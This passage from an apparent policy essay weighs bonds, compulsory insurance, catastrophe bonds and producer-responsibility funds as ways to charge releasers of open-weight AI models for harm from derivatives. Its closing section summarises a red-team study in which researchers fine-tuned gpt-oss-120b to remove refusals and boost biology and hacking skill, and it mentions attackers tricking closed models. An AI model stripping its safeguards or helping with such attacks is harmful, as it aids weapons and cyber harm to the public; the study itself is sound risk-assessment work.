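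Bonds have other weaknesses, which economists had already studied in employment, where an employer can require a deposit that workers lose if they are caught shirking. *Limits to Environmental Bonds* (Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy, 1991) drew on that research and identified three limits: moral hazard, liquidity constraints and legal restrictions. Moral hazard arises because an employer who keeps forfeited deposits has a reason to accuse honest workers, and a regulator that kept forfeited bonds would have the same incentive. Many people and small companies can't raise the deposit, and courts may refuse to enforce a forfeiture much larger than the actual loss.

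### What a bond costs and how much harm it covers

Suppose a releaser posts a $100 million bond by depositing the money in a safe account that earns five percentage points less than the releaser's other investments would. The bond costs the releaser $5 million a year even if nothing happens. If a derivative then does $10 billion of harm, the bond covers 1% of it.

Raising the bond to $10 billion would cover the full harm, but holding it would cost $500 million a year. If the chance of the harm is 0.1% a year, a levy equal to the expected harm would be only $10 million a year, one-fiftieth as much. The true cost of the bond is probably lower, because part of the five-point gap in returns is compensation for the risk of other investments. But even with a one-point gap, the bond would cost ten times the expected harm. In general, holding a full bond costs more than the expected harm whenever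 the yearly chance of harm is smaller than the gap in returns, which is likely for any rare disaster.

The smaller bond is affordable but gives the releaser little reason to be careful. A precaution that halved the chance of harm to 0.05% would prevent $5 million of expected harm a year but save the releaser only $50,000 a year in expected forfeiture. Any other assets that victims could win in court would add to the releaser's incentive.

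Most companies that need a bond pay a fee to a surety company, which guarantees the amount, instead of depositing cash. Gould, writing about construction contracts, explains that insurance exists to protect whoever buys it, whereas a bond gives the contractor no protection, and the guarantor's main duty is to make sure the contractor does the job. A surety that has to pay will normally try to recover the money from the company, so it has good reason to check the company before signing.

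### The Texas oil and gas wells

The best evidence on bonds comes from Texas. Oil and gas operators there are supposed to seal (or "plug") wells that stop producing, because an open well can contaminate groundwater, but many went out of business without doing so. *Continuing the Railroad Commission of Texas* (2001), a House Research Organization analysis for state legislators, reports that a state fund had by then paid to plug more than 16,500 abandoned wells and that plugging one cost $4,000 to $5,000. An operator with a clean record could avoid posting a bond by paying $100 a year. The Texas House Committee on Environmental Regulation's *Interim Report 2002* (2002) describes a few operators who bought inactive wells, sold the equipment, closed the business and left the unplugged wells to the state.

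In 2001 the legislature required every operator to post a bond, either $2 for each foot of well depth or a blanket amount for all its wells. The blanket bond was $25,000 for up to ten wells, $50,000 for up to a hundred and $250,000 for more. Until September 2004, an operator could instead pay a non-refundable fee of 12.5% of the bond each year. Under the blanket bond, an operator with a hundred wells had to guarantee only $500 a well, about a tenth of what it cost to plug one.

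Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used the state's records to measure the rule's effects. The rule took effect for each operator when its annual licence came up for renewal, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had assigned the renewal months, so operators couldn't choose when the rule applied to them. Boomhower could therefore compare the output of operators that already had bonds with that of operators that did not yet need them. The 8,235 operators that reported production in the six years before the rule were mostly small. A fifth of them earned less than $27,000 a year, and four fifths earned less than about $1.05 million.

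The table gives Boomhower's estimates of the share of operators that left the industry each year, counting years from March to February.

| Operators by size | 2001 | 2002, when the rule took effect | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

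After allowing for oil prices, Boomhower estimates that the rule raised the overall exit rate by five to seven percentage points. The exit rate did not jump similarly in Louisiana, which had no such rule. Output from the smallest 80% of operators fell by about 5%. Most of that production moved to larger operators with better environmental records. Some expensive production stopped altogether, but it may not have been worth its cost to society.

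Pollution fell much more than output. Operators leaving the industry abandoned about 16 wells a month before the rule and about three afterwards. Violations of water protection rules fell by about 23% per lease. Blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes out of control, fell by about 69% per active drilling rig, or 51% when Boomhower used Louisiana as a comparison. The blowout figures are less certain because they rest on statewide totals. According to the American Economic Association's summary of the study, *Risky business* (2019), violations fell among small drillers but not large ones, and the drillers with the worst records left.

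These small bonds had surprisingly large effects, probably because sureties screened drillers. Sureties based their fees on a driller's finances and safety record, so a driller with a bad record faced a high fee or could not get a bond at all. If this explanation is right, the bonds worked more by making every driller find a private company willing to vouch for it than by putting money at risk.

Bonds did not solve the whole problem, however. In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman followed wells in Texas and three other states from 1992 to 2023. The NBER's summary of the paper, *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), reports that idle wells that had changed hands were five percentage points less likely to be plugged five years later. Wells that ended up with small companies did worst. One explanation is that richer companies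 sell old wells to poorer ones to escape the cost of plugging, now typically $20,000 to $180,000 a well. Congress has also had to provide $4.7 billion to clean up abandoned wells, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense (2026), and the minimum bond on federal land is now $150,000 for a lease or $500,000 for all of an operator's wells in a state. Even so, Boyd reviewed American rules of this kind and concluded that they significantly improve both deterrence and the recovery of costs.

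### A bond for open weights

A Texas inspector can tell whether an operator has forfeited its bond by visiting the well and checking whether it is plugged. For open weights, someone would have to show that a derivative of the released model did the harm and that the attacker would have done less harm with another model. Fingerprints can sometimes help show the first, but not the second.

Returning the money is just as difficult. A driller gets its bond back after plugging the well, but copies of a model never expire, so the risk has no natural end date. Under Costanza and Perrings' rule, the releaser would have to prove that no derivative had done harm or ever would, which nobody could prove about copies on strangers' computers. The releaser would never get its money back, and the bond would become a levy set at the worst possible harm instead of the expected harm. If the state had to prove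 harm instead, the releaser would nearly always recover the money and lose only the interest.

A legislature could choose an arbitrary term, perhaps five years. A $100 million bond would then cost the releaser $25 million. The legislature could also return part of the money once a stronger open model made the old one irrelevant, which might take only months, as it did for Kimi K3. But a fraudster may still be using a derivative of the old model, and a victim may discover the damage long after the money is returned.

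For open-weight models, a bond loses its main advantage over a levy. A driller can plug its well as late as the last day of its licence, so a bond gives it a reason to do so throughout. A releaser can do almost nothing about the copies after publication, so a bond affects the same decision as a levy, at a higher cost.

In Texas, small drillers caused a disproportionate share of the pollution, and the bond rule pushed out the worst of them. A bond requirement for open-weight models could push out the wrong releasers. Universities and hobbyists would struggle to post a bond, but their models are usually weaker than those of Alibaba or OpenAI, which could post one easily. A surety would probably look mainly at the releaser's bank balance, because there is no record of past claims for derivative harm.

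Bonds would make more sense for promises that a releaser can keep after publication, such as a promise to release a model in stages, give investigators its test results, or warn software companies about the flaws the model can find. A regulator could check that these promises were kept without tracing any derivative, and experience in Texas suggests that even a modest bond can get results when the duty is this clear. The money would not pay for the harm that derivatives do, but it would give releasers a reason to do the few things they can still do.

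### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear precedent

Insurance can cover a large harm without tying up an equally large sum. If a release has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm, the expected cost is $1 million a year. Holding a full bond would cost $50 million a year at the five-point gap used earlier. An insurer with many such policies would need much less in reserve than their combined coverage, so it could charge closer to $1 million. This works only if the accidents are largely unrelated, so it works badly if a single widely copied derivative can hurt people everywhere at once.

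Nuclear power posed a similar problem, because an accident could cost more than any operator or insurer could pay. American law requires each reactor operator to carry private insurance of several hundred million dollars. If an accident costs more than that, all the operators must contribute, which brings the total coverage above $10 billion.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a similar regime for developers of the most advanced AI, separate from the government indemnity for uninsurable disasters. It would apply to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The law might define them by the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure, the type of threat (such as biological weapons) or the target (such as a power grid).

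The developer's liability would be strict and exclusive, so victims could not sue anyone else. Trout argues that exclusivity reduces litigation and lets insurers commit more money, because one accident can't produce claims against several of their customers. Liability would also be capped. Bankruptcy already limits what developers can lose, so a cap well above their assets, with compulsory insurance up to that amount, would make them face more of the cost than they do now. Trout doubts that a cap much above, say, $200 billion would make anyone more careful.

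Ramakrishnan's example of a developer with $5 billion and a possible $200 billion catastrophe shows why a cap on required insurance need not ruin the incentive to take precautions. Suppose the developer must buy $50 billion of insurance, and the insurer charges exactly the expected payout. If the developer spends $10 million on precautions, the chance of catastrophe is 1% and the premium is $500 million. Spending $50 million lowers the chance to 0.5% and the premium to $250 million. Spending $200 million lowers them to 0.1% and $50 million. The safest option now costs the developer the least, at $250 million in all, although the insurance covers only a quarter of the harm. As with an advance charge, somebody has to be able to tell how the chance of catastrophe differs between these options.

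Trout's additional reason for making insurance compulsory is the winner's curse, in which the companies that go furthest in a risky business are likely to be the ones that most underestimate the risk. With insurance, a company pays a premium based on the insurer's estimate of the risk rather than relying on its own. Insurers also tend to charge extra for risks they don't understand, so a releaser whose model will go to unknown people for unknown purposes would face high premiums.

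Much of Trout's case depends on what nuclear insurers do besides paying claims. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool with a monopoly on cover for harm to the public, sends specialised engineers to inspect plants and shares their recommendations with its customers. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual owned by the utilities, requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which the industry regulates itself. When managers at one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took them to the company's board and the government regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

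Before publication, an insurer could commission a test attack on the model, require the developer to filter the training data, or refuse to cover the release. It would have very little to inspect once the model was published. A nuclear insurer can threaten to cancel a policy, which forces the operator to fix the problem or shut the reactor, but if an insurer cancelled a releaser's policy, the weights would still be on thousands of computers.

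Cancellation is another problem because insurance policies usually last a year and derivatives last much longer. A reactor's operator can pay premiums from its revenue, but a releaser may earn nothing from an old model and may not exist in five years. The law would have to require a single premium at release that covered a fixed period. An insurer would set the premium using something like the levy formula, p × D × T, plus its own costs and profit. One advantage of leaving the estimate to a private insurer is that it loses its own money if the estimate is badly wrong.

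### A narrow mandate

Insurance can also make people more careless, because the insurer pays for their mistakes. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when insurance's good effects outweigh this one. Trout works for an AI insurer, which did not fund the research but would presumably gain from compulsory cover.

Trout argues that insurance makes companies more careful only under two conditions. Something must already be making them less careful than they should be, such as too little money to pay for an accident, pressure from competitors or overconfidence. Insurers must also be able to do something about it, for example by charging risky customers more, inspecting them, making cover conditional on precautions or paying for safety research. Critics have found cases where insurers made the problem worse, some by charging too little to win customers and others by encouraging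 companies to tick boxes or hide information. Trout finds that insurance does least for small risks and for accidents that hurt a company's own customers, since those customers can take their business elsewhere. It has the most potential for catastrophes that hurt outsiders, and Trout thinks advanced AI poses this kind of risk.

Trout therefore recommends a narrow mandate over a broad one that lets companies buy almost any policy. The narrow mandate would cover only catastrophic risks, apply to a few major developers and encourage them to form a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual. It would also bar pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure, because a captive leaves the risk with that company and is unlikely to discipline it.

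For open weights, the narrowness is sensible because it would spare a university with a small model. It is also a serious limitation, because it would leave out most of the harm that derivatives probably do now, such as fraud and synthetic abuse images. Chinese releasers such as Moonshot and Alibaba would also be difficult to include. Members of a mutual would compete with each other, a problem nuclear power largely avoided, and closed developers might use their votes to make cover expensive for rivals that give their models away.

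### Insurance needs liability behind it

Gabriel Weil and Arnold point out that an insurance requirement without liability does not make firms bear the costs they cause. An insurer pays what its customer owes, so if courts won't hold releasers responsible for what strangers do with their models, the insurer will never have to pay. Suppose a releaser must carry $1 billion of cover, but victims of derivatives win against releasers in one case out of a thousand. The policy would be cheap, the releaser would meet its legal duty, and the victims would get almost nothing. Trout's proposal avoids this by creating strict liability along with the mandate, but that requires first settling whether it is fair to hold a releaser strictly liable for a stranger's crime.

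No insurer is known to offer releasers a policy against what strangers do with modified copies of their models, although a large company might have negotiated one privately. Trout writes that insurance policies typically exclude catastrophic risks. Since January 2026, American insurers have also had optional standard clauses for excluding generative AI harm from general liability policies. Some specialist insurers do sell AI cover, but mostly to companies that use or sell AI systems they control, whose risks are much easier to judge than those of an open model in the hands of unknown people.

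If insurers refuse to cover a release at any price, requiring insurance amounts to banning the release. Some people would welcome that for the most dangerous models, because they think a release nobody will insure should not happen. But an insurer's refusal is poor evidence that a model is dangerous, since it may only mean that the insurer has no data, and nobody has much data on derivative harm.

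### Catastrophe bonds

Investors, rather than an insurer, could take the risk by buying catastrophe bonds. Unlike an assurance bond, a catastrophe bond puts investors' money at stake. Insurers use these bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes. They collect the investors' money at the start, keep it in safe assets and pay interest above the usual rate. If the specified disaster happens before the bond ends, the investors lose some or all of their money and the insurer uses it to pay claims. Otherwise the investors get it back.

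Suppose a group of large releasers raises $500 million in this way and pays investors four percentage points more than a safe investment would. The cover costs the group $20 million a year. Investors who accept four points for the risk of losing everything presumably think the yearly chance of a disaster is below 4%, since they would want some profit on top of their expected loss. If investors demand eight points on the next bond, they have become more worried, and regulators learn this without making their own estimate.

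The disaster that triggers a catastrophe bond is hard to define for AI. A hurricane bond can pay out when the wind reaches a certain speed at a given place, so nobody has to argue about who caused the damage. A bond that paid whenever cyberattacks cost a country more than $20 billion in a year would be similarly easy to settle, and the money could go to victims whichever model the attackers had used. But its price would reflect the danger of all cyberattacks, and a releaser that made its own model safer would barely change it. A bond that paid only for attacks using derivatives of one company's models would reward that company for being careful, but it would require the same proof of origin as an assurance bond, and investors would have a strong reason to dispute that proof.

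## Extended producer responsibility

Under extended producer responsibility (EPR), producers pay continuously to deal with products their customers have finished with, whereas a bond or an insurance policy pays out only after something has gone wrong. For open models, the equivalent would be for releasers to pay into a common fund used to limit the harm from derivatives.

### The original idea

The Swedish researcher Thomas Lindhqvist proposed extended producer responsibility (EPR) in a 1990 report to Sweden's environment ministry. His *Extended Producer Responsibility in Cleaner Production* (2000) defines it as a policy principle for improving products over their whole life by extending the manufacturer's responsibility, especially to taking back, recycling and disposing of them. A car maker that has to pay for scrapping its cars, for example, has a reason to design cars that are cheaper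 to scrap, whereas it can ignore that cost when local taxes cover it.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, similarly defines a scheme in *Extended producer responsibility* as one that moves responsibility from municipalities to producers and gives producers incentives to consider the environment when they design products. About 400 schemes were operating worldwide by 2016, according to the OECD's *Extended producer responsibility* (2016).

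Physical responsibility means taking the product back and handling it, while financial responsibility means paying somebody else to do so. Lindhqvist favoured combining the two, because the companies that pay the costs then also control them. Releasers of open models can't take the weights back, so they can bear only financial responsibility and what Lindhqvist calls informative responsibility, the duty to tell others about a product's properties.

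EPRS's *Extended producer responsibility* (2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, gives another reason for such schemes. If the public pays for a product's waste, the producer is in effect subsidized, which distorts competition. This applies quite well to AI, since a closed developer pays staff to watch for misuse and ban the people responsible, while a releaser leaves the equivalent work to others.

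### How a European electronics scheme works

A company that wants to sell household fridges in Germany must first register with stiftung ear, the national register for electronics. To register, the company must provide a guarantee that will remain valid if it goes bankrupt, and it must renew the guarantee every year.

The company also has to finance the treatment of old equipment. The EU rule is *Article 12 Financing in respect of WEEE from private households*, where WEEE stands for waste electrical and electronic equipment. For products sold after 13 August 2005, each producer pays for the waste from its own products, either individually or through a collective scheme. For older products, the producers on the market when the costs arise share them, for example by market share. Under that split, a company that sells a fifth of this year's fridges pays a fifth of the cost of treating the old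 ones, including those whose makers no longer exist.

Most producers join a collective organisation. In France, the producer pays the organisation a fee and the organisation takes over the producer's obligations, according to ADEME, the state's environment agency. The fee may vary with the product's design, a practice called eco-modulation. France introduced it in 2010, and fifteen of nineteen French schemes now use bonuses or penalties (Laurent 2026, *2025 overview of modulation in EPR schemes*).

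The guarantee exists for the company that sells thousands of fridges and then vanishes. It can be membership of a suitable scheme, recycling insurance or a blocked bank account. stiftung ear's *Regulations guarantee amount (PBÜ)* (2024) sets the amount in Germany. Under the usual method, it is

guarantee = tonnes sold × expected return rate × disposal cost per tonne

For fridges and similar equipment, the 2025 values are a return rate of 52% and a cost of €225 a tonne, so a company selling 1,000 tonnes must guarantee €117,000. For phones and other small computing equipment, the rate is 14% and the cost is €30 a tonne, so the same weight requires only €4,200. The guarantee can last up to 19 years for fridges and 12 for small computing equipment.

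This resembles the levy formula, with an amount, a probability and a cost. The German register can estimate the numbers because people have been returning old fridges for decades. The requirement is cheaper to satisfy than a full assurance bond because it covers the expected cost instead of the worst case, and a producer that joins a recognised scheme doesn't have to set aside its own money.

### Whether the fees changed design

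European schemes have raised money and increased collection. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation* (2025) found that EU countries collected about 65% more electronic waste in 2021 than in 2012. But 24 of the 27 countries missed their collection targets, and 46% of the waste was not collected separately. Some of that waste was exported illegally, some ended up in scrap metal, and some can't be accounted for.

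The effect on design has been much weaker. The Commission concluded that the electronics directive gives producers little incentive to make more sustainable products. An earlier OECD study of several schemes found that they contribute to better design but seldom trigger it. According to the study, a scheme's effect is also hard to isolate because material and transport costs push companies in the same direction.

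One reason, according to Hauschke (2026) in *Rewiring Producer Responsibility for E-Waste*, a brief for the environmental group EEB, is that the fees are too low relative to product prices to influence design. Hauschke adds that they differ between countries. At the German figure of €30 a tonne, disposing of a 200-gram phone costs 0.6 cents, so even a fee ten times higher would not persuade a manufacturer to redesign it. Among French critics, the consultant Flore Berlingen said at a 2023 event that design-based adjustments, most of them bonuses, made up a very small share of all fees (Resource Recycling, 2023).

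There is some evidence that larger adjustments would work. In *Testing eco-modulation policy incentives*, Erdmann and Walkowitz had 377 industry professionals choose product designs under different fees. They report that adjusted fees moved people towards more sustainable designs, whereas the usual fee by weight mainly led them to make products lighter. The schemes also weakened the influence of participants' own environmental values, an effect like that of the fines at the Israeli day-care centres. I expect a smaller effect in practice, because people probably notice a fee they have just read about in an experiment more than 0.6 cents in a company's accounts.

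Manufacturers dislike the adjustments. *Realigning targets and practices for effective e-waste management* (2024), by the electronics industry association DIGITALEUROPE, asked the EU to prohibit them. A scheme for AI would likely meet similar resistance to rewarding careful releasers, which is the feature that distinguishes EPR from simple fundraising.

### Where the comparison with open weights fails

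Nearly every fridge becomes waste, at a fairly predictable time and cost. Very few derivatives do serious harm, and the harm may come next week or in ten years. The people responsible often intend it, whereas people who throw away fridges mean no harm. A scheme for open models would therefore have to prepare for crimes rather than pay for a routine service, as a waste scheme does.

The fee is hard to apply to open-weight models because nobody knows how many copies exist. An electronics producer pays by weight or by unit, so its fees roughly double if it sells twice as many phones. A model releaser publishes one file, and others copy it at almost no cost. Charging per download would have the same faults here as in a levy.

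Modified copies of a model can also be hard to trace to the original releaser, whereas a discarded fridge still carries its maker's mark. EU law requires the mark, which makes it possible to charge producers for their own waste. Most models on Hugging Face don't name the family they come from, and a student model contains none of its teacher's weights. The EU rule for pre-2005 equipment fits open models better because it divides costs among current producers regardless of who made each item. A fund for derivatives could work the same way, but a releaser's bill would then no longer depend on its conduct.

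Charging for models that are already public would also be legally difficult in Europe. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the part of the electronics directive that made producers pay for waste from solar panels sold between August 2005 and August 2012. The European Commission explains that the court found the retroactive effect unjustified. A fund could instead charge companies for new releases and spend some of the money on the derivatives of old ones, although a company that stopped releasing models would then pay nothing.

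The closest parallel is a used product that leaves the scheme's territory. According to Hauschke, EU countries exported an estimated 0.6 million tonnes of used electronics for reuse in 2020 and another 0.5 million tonnes illegally, and a further 1.5 million tonnes could not be accounted for. The fees stay in Europe even when the waste ends up elsewhere. Hauschke puts the loss to African economies at 340 to 380 million euros a year.

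The same gap exists for used cars. Hauschke, Arditi and Arbinolo, in *On the road to effective producer responsibility for vehicles*, assume a fee of €46 per car and 6.4 to 8.9 million cars exported to Africa, which comes to €295 to €409 million in fees that were not transferred with the cars. The Commission proposed a tracking system, the Move Hub, that would let fees be transferred with a car between EU countries but not outside the EU.

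In 2022 researchers from the Netherlands, Nigeria and Britain proposed closing this gap with "ultimate producer responsibility". Resource Recycling reported that, under the proposal, European schemes would send money to the countries that import Europe's old electronics. A fund for open models would need a similar arrangement from the start, because anyone in the world can download the weights as soon as they are published. The fund could divide money between countries according to their reported losses from the relevant crimes, which requires only rough statistics, though it could not track each copy as the Move Hub tracks a car.

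### What a fund for open models could pay for

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) argues that developers of open models would find it very difficult, if not impossible, to meet obligations that make them responsible for downstream use. A duty to pay into a fund avoids this difficulty, because a releaser can pay for defences against downstream uses it can't control. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) makes the broader case for such defences. Without them, the main way to avoid unacceptable harm from open models is to restrict openness, so funding these defences could let governments tolerate releases they would otherwise want to stop.

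The fund could pay people to search hosting sites for derivatives advertised as tools for fraud or abuse and to ask the sites to remove them. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which came out of an April 2024 workshop with the code-hosting company GitHub, includes moderation by hosts, monitoring for misuse and channels for reporting incidents. Such monitoring is fairly cheap, but it misses private copies.

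The fund could also finance a register of derivatives. Developers rarely measure the energy use, water use and emissions of whole families of open models, and Raza, Zarubiieva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call for a shared system to track them. A register built for that purpose could also record safety incidents.

An incident response team would collect reports, warn likely targets and try to identify the model. This work is useful even if the team never finds out who made the model. If twenty small companies report the same new kind of attack in a week, the team can warn other likely targets before it knows which weights the attacker used.

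Defensive patching means finding and fixing software flaws before attackers exploit them. The kind of small business that testers thought Kimi K3 could attack rarely has security staff, so the fund could pay for updates to the free software these businesses depend on, or pay someone to install the updates.

For biological weapons, the fund could support DNA synthesis screening, since an attacker who got good instructions from a derivative would still need the material. Companies that make pieces of DNA to order can check each order against the sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. The fund could pay for the software and for experts to review suspicious orders, especially at small companies that can't afford either.

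Compensating victims is much harder because most of them can't show what harmed them, unlike people injured by a vaccine. Victims of synthetic abuse images may be an exception, since modified open models are reportedly the most common tools for making such images. The fund could presume that an open model was involved and pay for counselling and for getting the images taken down.

Much of this work, such as fixing security flaws, also protects people against attackers who use closed models or no AI at all, so releasers could reasonably object to paying the whole cost. If a patching programme costs $50 million a year and open releases account for a fifth of the risk it reduces, releasers should pay $10 million, and closed developers and taxpayers should pay the rest. The one-fifth would be a guess, but a wrong guess would do less damage than a bad estimate of the total harm, because nobody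 would pay more than the cost of the programme.

Tech Policy Press' *Building an AI Superfund* proposes a broader arrangement, modelled on climate laws, in which AI developers would pay part of the public cost of recovering from attacks. It concedes that tracing a meaningful share of attacks to advances in AI is a big assumption. It is more optimistic about dividing the cost among developers, noting that Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accounted for 45 foundation models, the large general models on which others build. Counting models would be a poor way to divide the cost, since a company could owe more for ten harmless small models than for one very dangerous large one. The list also omits Chinese releasers such as Alibaba and Moonshot.

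### Careful and careless releasers

A common fund weakens the incentive to be careful, because members share each other's costs. Suppose ten releasers have equally popular models and the fund compensates all the harm their derivatives do. Nine are careful, and each one's derivatives do $2 million of harm a year. The tenth is careless, and its derivatives do $8 million. The total is $26 million, so each releaser pays $2.6 million. The careful ones pay $600,000 more than the harm from their own models, and the careless one pays $5.4 million less.

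Suppose the careless releaser could filter its training data for $1 million a year and cut its harm to $2 million. The fund's costs would fall to $20 million and each releaser's fee to $2 million. The careless releaser would save only $600,000 in fees, so it would not filter, even though filtering would prevent $6 million of harm. Under a levy equal to the expected harm, it would save $6 million, so it would filter.

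A large enough adjustment to the fee can fix this. In this example, a $500,000 penalty for unfiltered models would make filtering worthwhile for the releaser, who would then save $1.1 million by filtering. If filtering cost $3 million, it would still be worthwhile for society, but the penalty would have to be at least $2.4 million, nearly doubling the releaser's fee. European schemes have rarely made adjustments that large relative to the product's price.

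The incentive is weaker still if the fund spends on defences instead of compensation. A budget for DNA screening depends on what screening costs and would barely change if one member published a more dangerous model. The fund's greatest practical advantage over a levy is that officials can set the total without estimating the harm, by getting quotes for screening orders or running a response team. But for the same reason, a releaser can't use its bill to judge whether its model is worth publishing.

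A legislature could combine the two methods by charging each releaser according to measured risk and spending the money through a common fund. This would be a levy with earmarked revenue, so it would need the same difficult measurements. A simpler compromise would divide the cost of defences among releasers by broad risk class and charge nothing for models that clearly can't help with hacking or weapons. The classes would be crude, but a mistake would shift part of a known cost from one releaser to another rather than create an unfounded charge of hundreds of millions.

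### Who sets the terms

With a levy, a government agency sets the rate and the money usually goes to the state. In most electronics schemes, producers fund an organisation that sets the fees and arranges collection and recycling. For open models, such an organisation could have better information for setting fees. Releasers know what they removed from their training data and what their internal tests found, and they may tell technical staff bound by confidentiality more than they would tell an official who can fine them.

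But all the members would gain from a low estimate of the risk. An organisation that only promises to spend its budget loses nothing by underestimating the risk, whereas an insurer would lose its own money. Hauschke proposes binding targets for electronics organisations, with producers still legally and financially responsible if their organisation fails. An AI fund could have similar targets, such as screening 95% of DNA orders or answering reports of attacks within a day, which are much easier to check than a claim that a model is safe. If the fund missed them, its members would have to pay more.

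Global Recycling's *Which EPR Design is More Efficient?* (2026) describes a study that found that responsibility for running the whole operation mattered more than whether organisations competed, though competition added further benefits. Hauschke warns that organisations competing for producers may start a race to the bottom on fees. This danger seems greater for AI, because an electronics producer eventually sees whether anyone collected the waste, whereas a fund that charges low fees and does too little against a rare biological attack may look fine for years. One fund with outside supervision is probably safer, especially since few companies release models dangerous enough to matter.

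A single fund could still treat small releasers badly. If votes follow contributions and contributions follow downloads, Alibaba and a few others would control the fund. They could demand expensive tests before every release, or give discounts only for measures that large companies can afford, such as training a second version of a model for comparison. If every releaser had one vote instead, hundreds of hobbyists could vote to make Alibaba pay for everything.

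Hauschke wants recyclers, municipalities and civil society groups to have a real role in decisions about electronics schemes. For open models, the equivalents would be security researchers, hosting sites and victims' groups, with a public regulator approving the fees. A legal exemption for small, low-risk models would also help, because a university could then publish one without depending on the goodwill of its larger competitors.

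## Estimating the risk of derivatives before release

A risk-based levy, an insurance premium and a fee graded by risk class all require someone to estimate, before publication, how much harm a release will add. The hardest part to estimate is p, the added probability of harm per year. Open models are hard to track once downloaded, as Casper and colleagues note, so there is hardly any record of what past derivatives have done, and the worst kinds of harm have never happened. A regulator would have to rely on tests of the model and on expert opinion.

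### Choosing the comparison

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) did much to shape the idea of judging open models by their marginal risk. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI, lists that paper's six steps. An analyst specifies the threat, estimates the risk that exists without open models, and examines existing defences. The analyst then presents evidence of the risk the release adds, considers how hard it would be to defend against that added risk, and states the assumptions and uncertainties.

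Estimating the risk from fraudulent emails requires finding out how many such emails criminals already send and how many spam filters stop. The estimate needs evidence of how many more people would lose money because of the release, not just evidence that the model can write a convincing email.

Kapoor and colleagues found too little research to determine how much open models added to threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. They also found that earlier studies disagreed partly because they examined different steps of the risk assessment under different assumptions. Models have become far more capable since 2024, so any reassurance from that time is out of date, but the method of assessing what open models add to a threat still applies.

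The estimated risk depends heavily on which models the release is compared with. In a British and American test of real flaws in Chrome's engine, Kimi K3 scored 32%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

| Comparison | Best score without K3 | What K3 adds |
|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 0% | 32 points |
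| Open models already published | 24% | 8 points |
| Leading closed models | 76% | Nothing |

Comparing K3 with no model would mean charging Moonshot for attacks that people could already carry out with GLM-5.2, the best open model before K3. If open models were compared with closed ones, the charge would nearly always be zero, because open models trail closed ones on hacking, as UK AISI found. That would be too low, since closed models are harder to misuse.

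Existing open models are therefore the best of the three comparisons, but they are imperfect because some people trick closed models into helping them. The ideal comparison is the most useful tool that someone intent on harm could actually get. If tricking closed models gave attackers the equivalent of a 28% score, K3 would add four points instead of eight.

Releasers can also choose the comparison that suits them. When Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro, it said it aimed not to extend the "absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026). Closed models presumably set that frontier, so Moonshot could achieve its aim and still greatly increase what anonymous people can do, as it probably did with K3.1 Pro.

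Comparing scores also misses the risk that an open release could make closed models more dangerous, even when the release adds no risk by its own score. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers may be able to use an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed models, where monitoring makes those weaknesses harder to find directly.

### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

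Developers of open models used to report how often the published version refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this is flawed because a determined attacker will change the model. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, they tried to find out how dangerous someone could make it.

They imagined an attacker who had strong technical skills, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They then played the attacker using OpenAI's reinforcement learning methods, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward.

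The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which lowered its refusal rate to nearly 0% and left its general abilities intact. For biology, they trained it on specialist questions and on using a web browser. For hacking, they trained it on 264 challenges from hacking competitions, in which players break into deliberately flawed systems.

The researchers compared the results with those of three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and of OpenAI's closed model o3. In biology they used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to approximate what an attacker might get by tricking the public version. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model would give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

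On OpenAI's biology tests, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. It generally did better than the open models, though sometimes by a margin that could be due to chance. The non-profit SecureBio ran four more tests, on which the fine-tuned model matched o3 on average and scored three to five points above DeepSeek R1 with a web browser.

The extra training hardly helped with hacking. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3, and no model, including o3, could take over any of the simulated networks without hints. Most failures were general, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve three quarters of them. An attacker could try that often on a private copy of the software, but probably not on a live system without being noticed.

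OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concludes that attackers could not fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to the High level, and that releasing it would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that the release may have added a small amount of biological capability.

This was a serious test, but its flaws bias the result in opposite directions. The researchers fine-tuned their own model, gpt-oss, but not the other open models, so the comparison probably exaggerates what gpt-oss added. They also used fairly little specialist data and simple tools, so they may have underestimated what an attacker could achieve. A regulator could not have calculated a charge from the result, because "a small amount" is not a probability.

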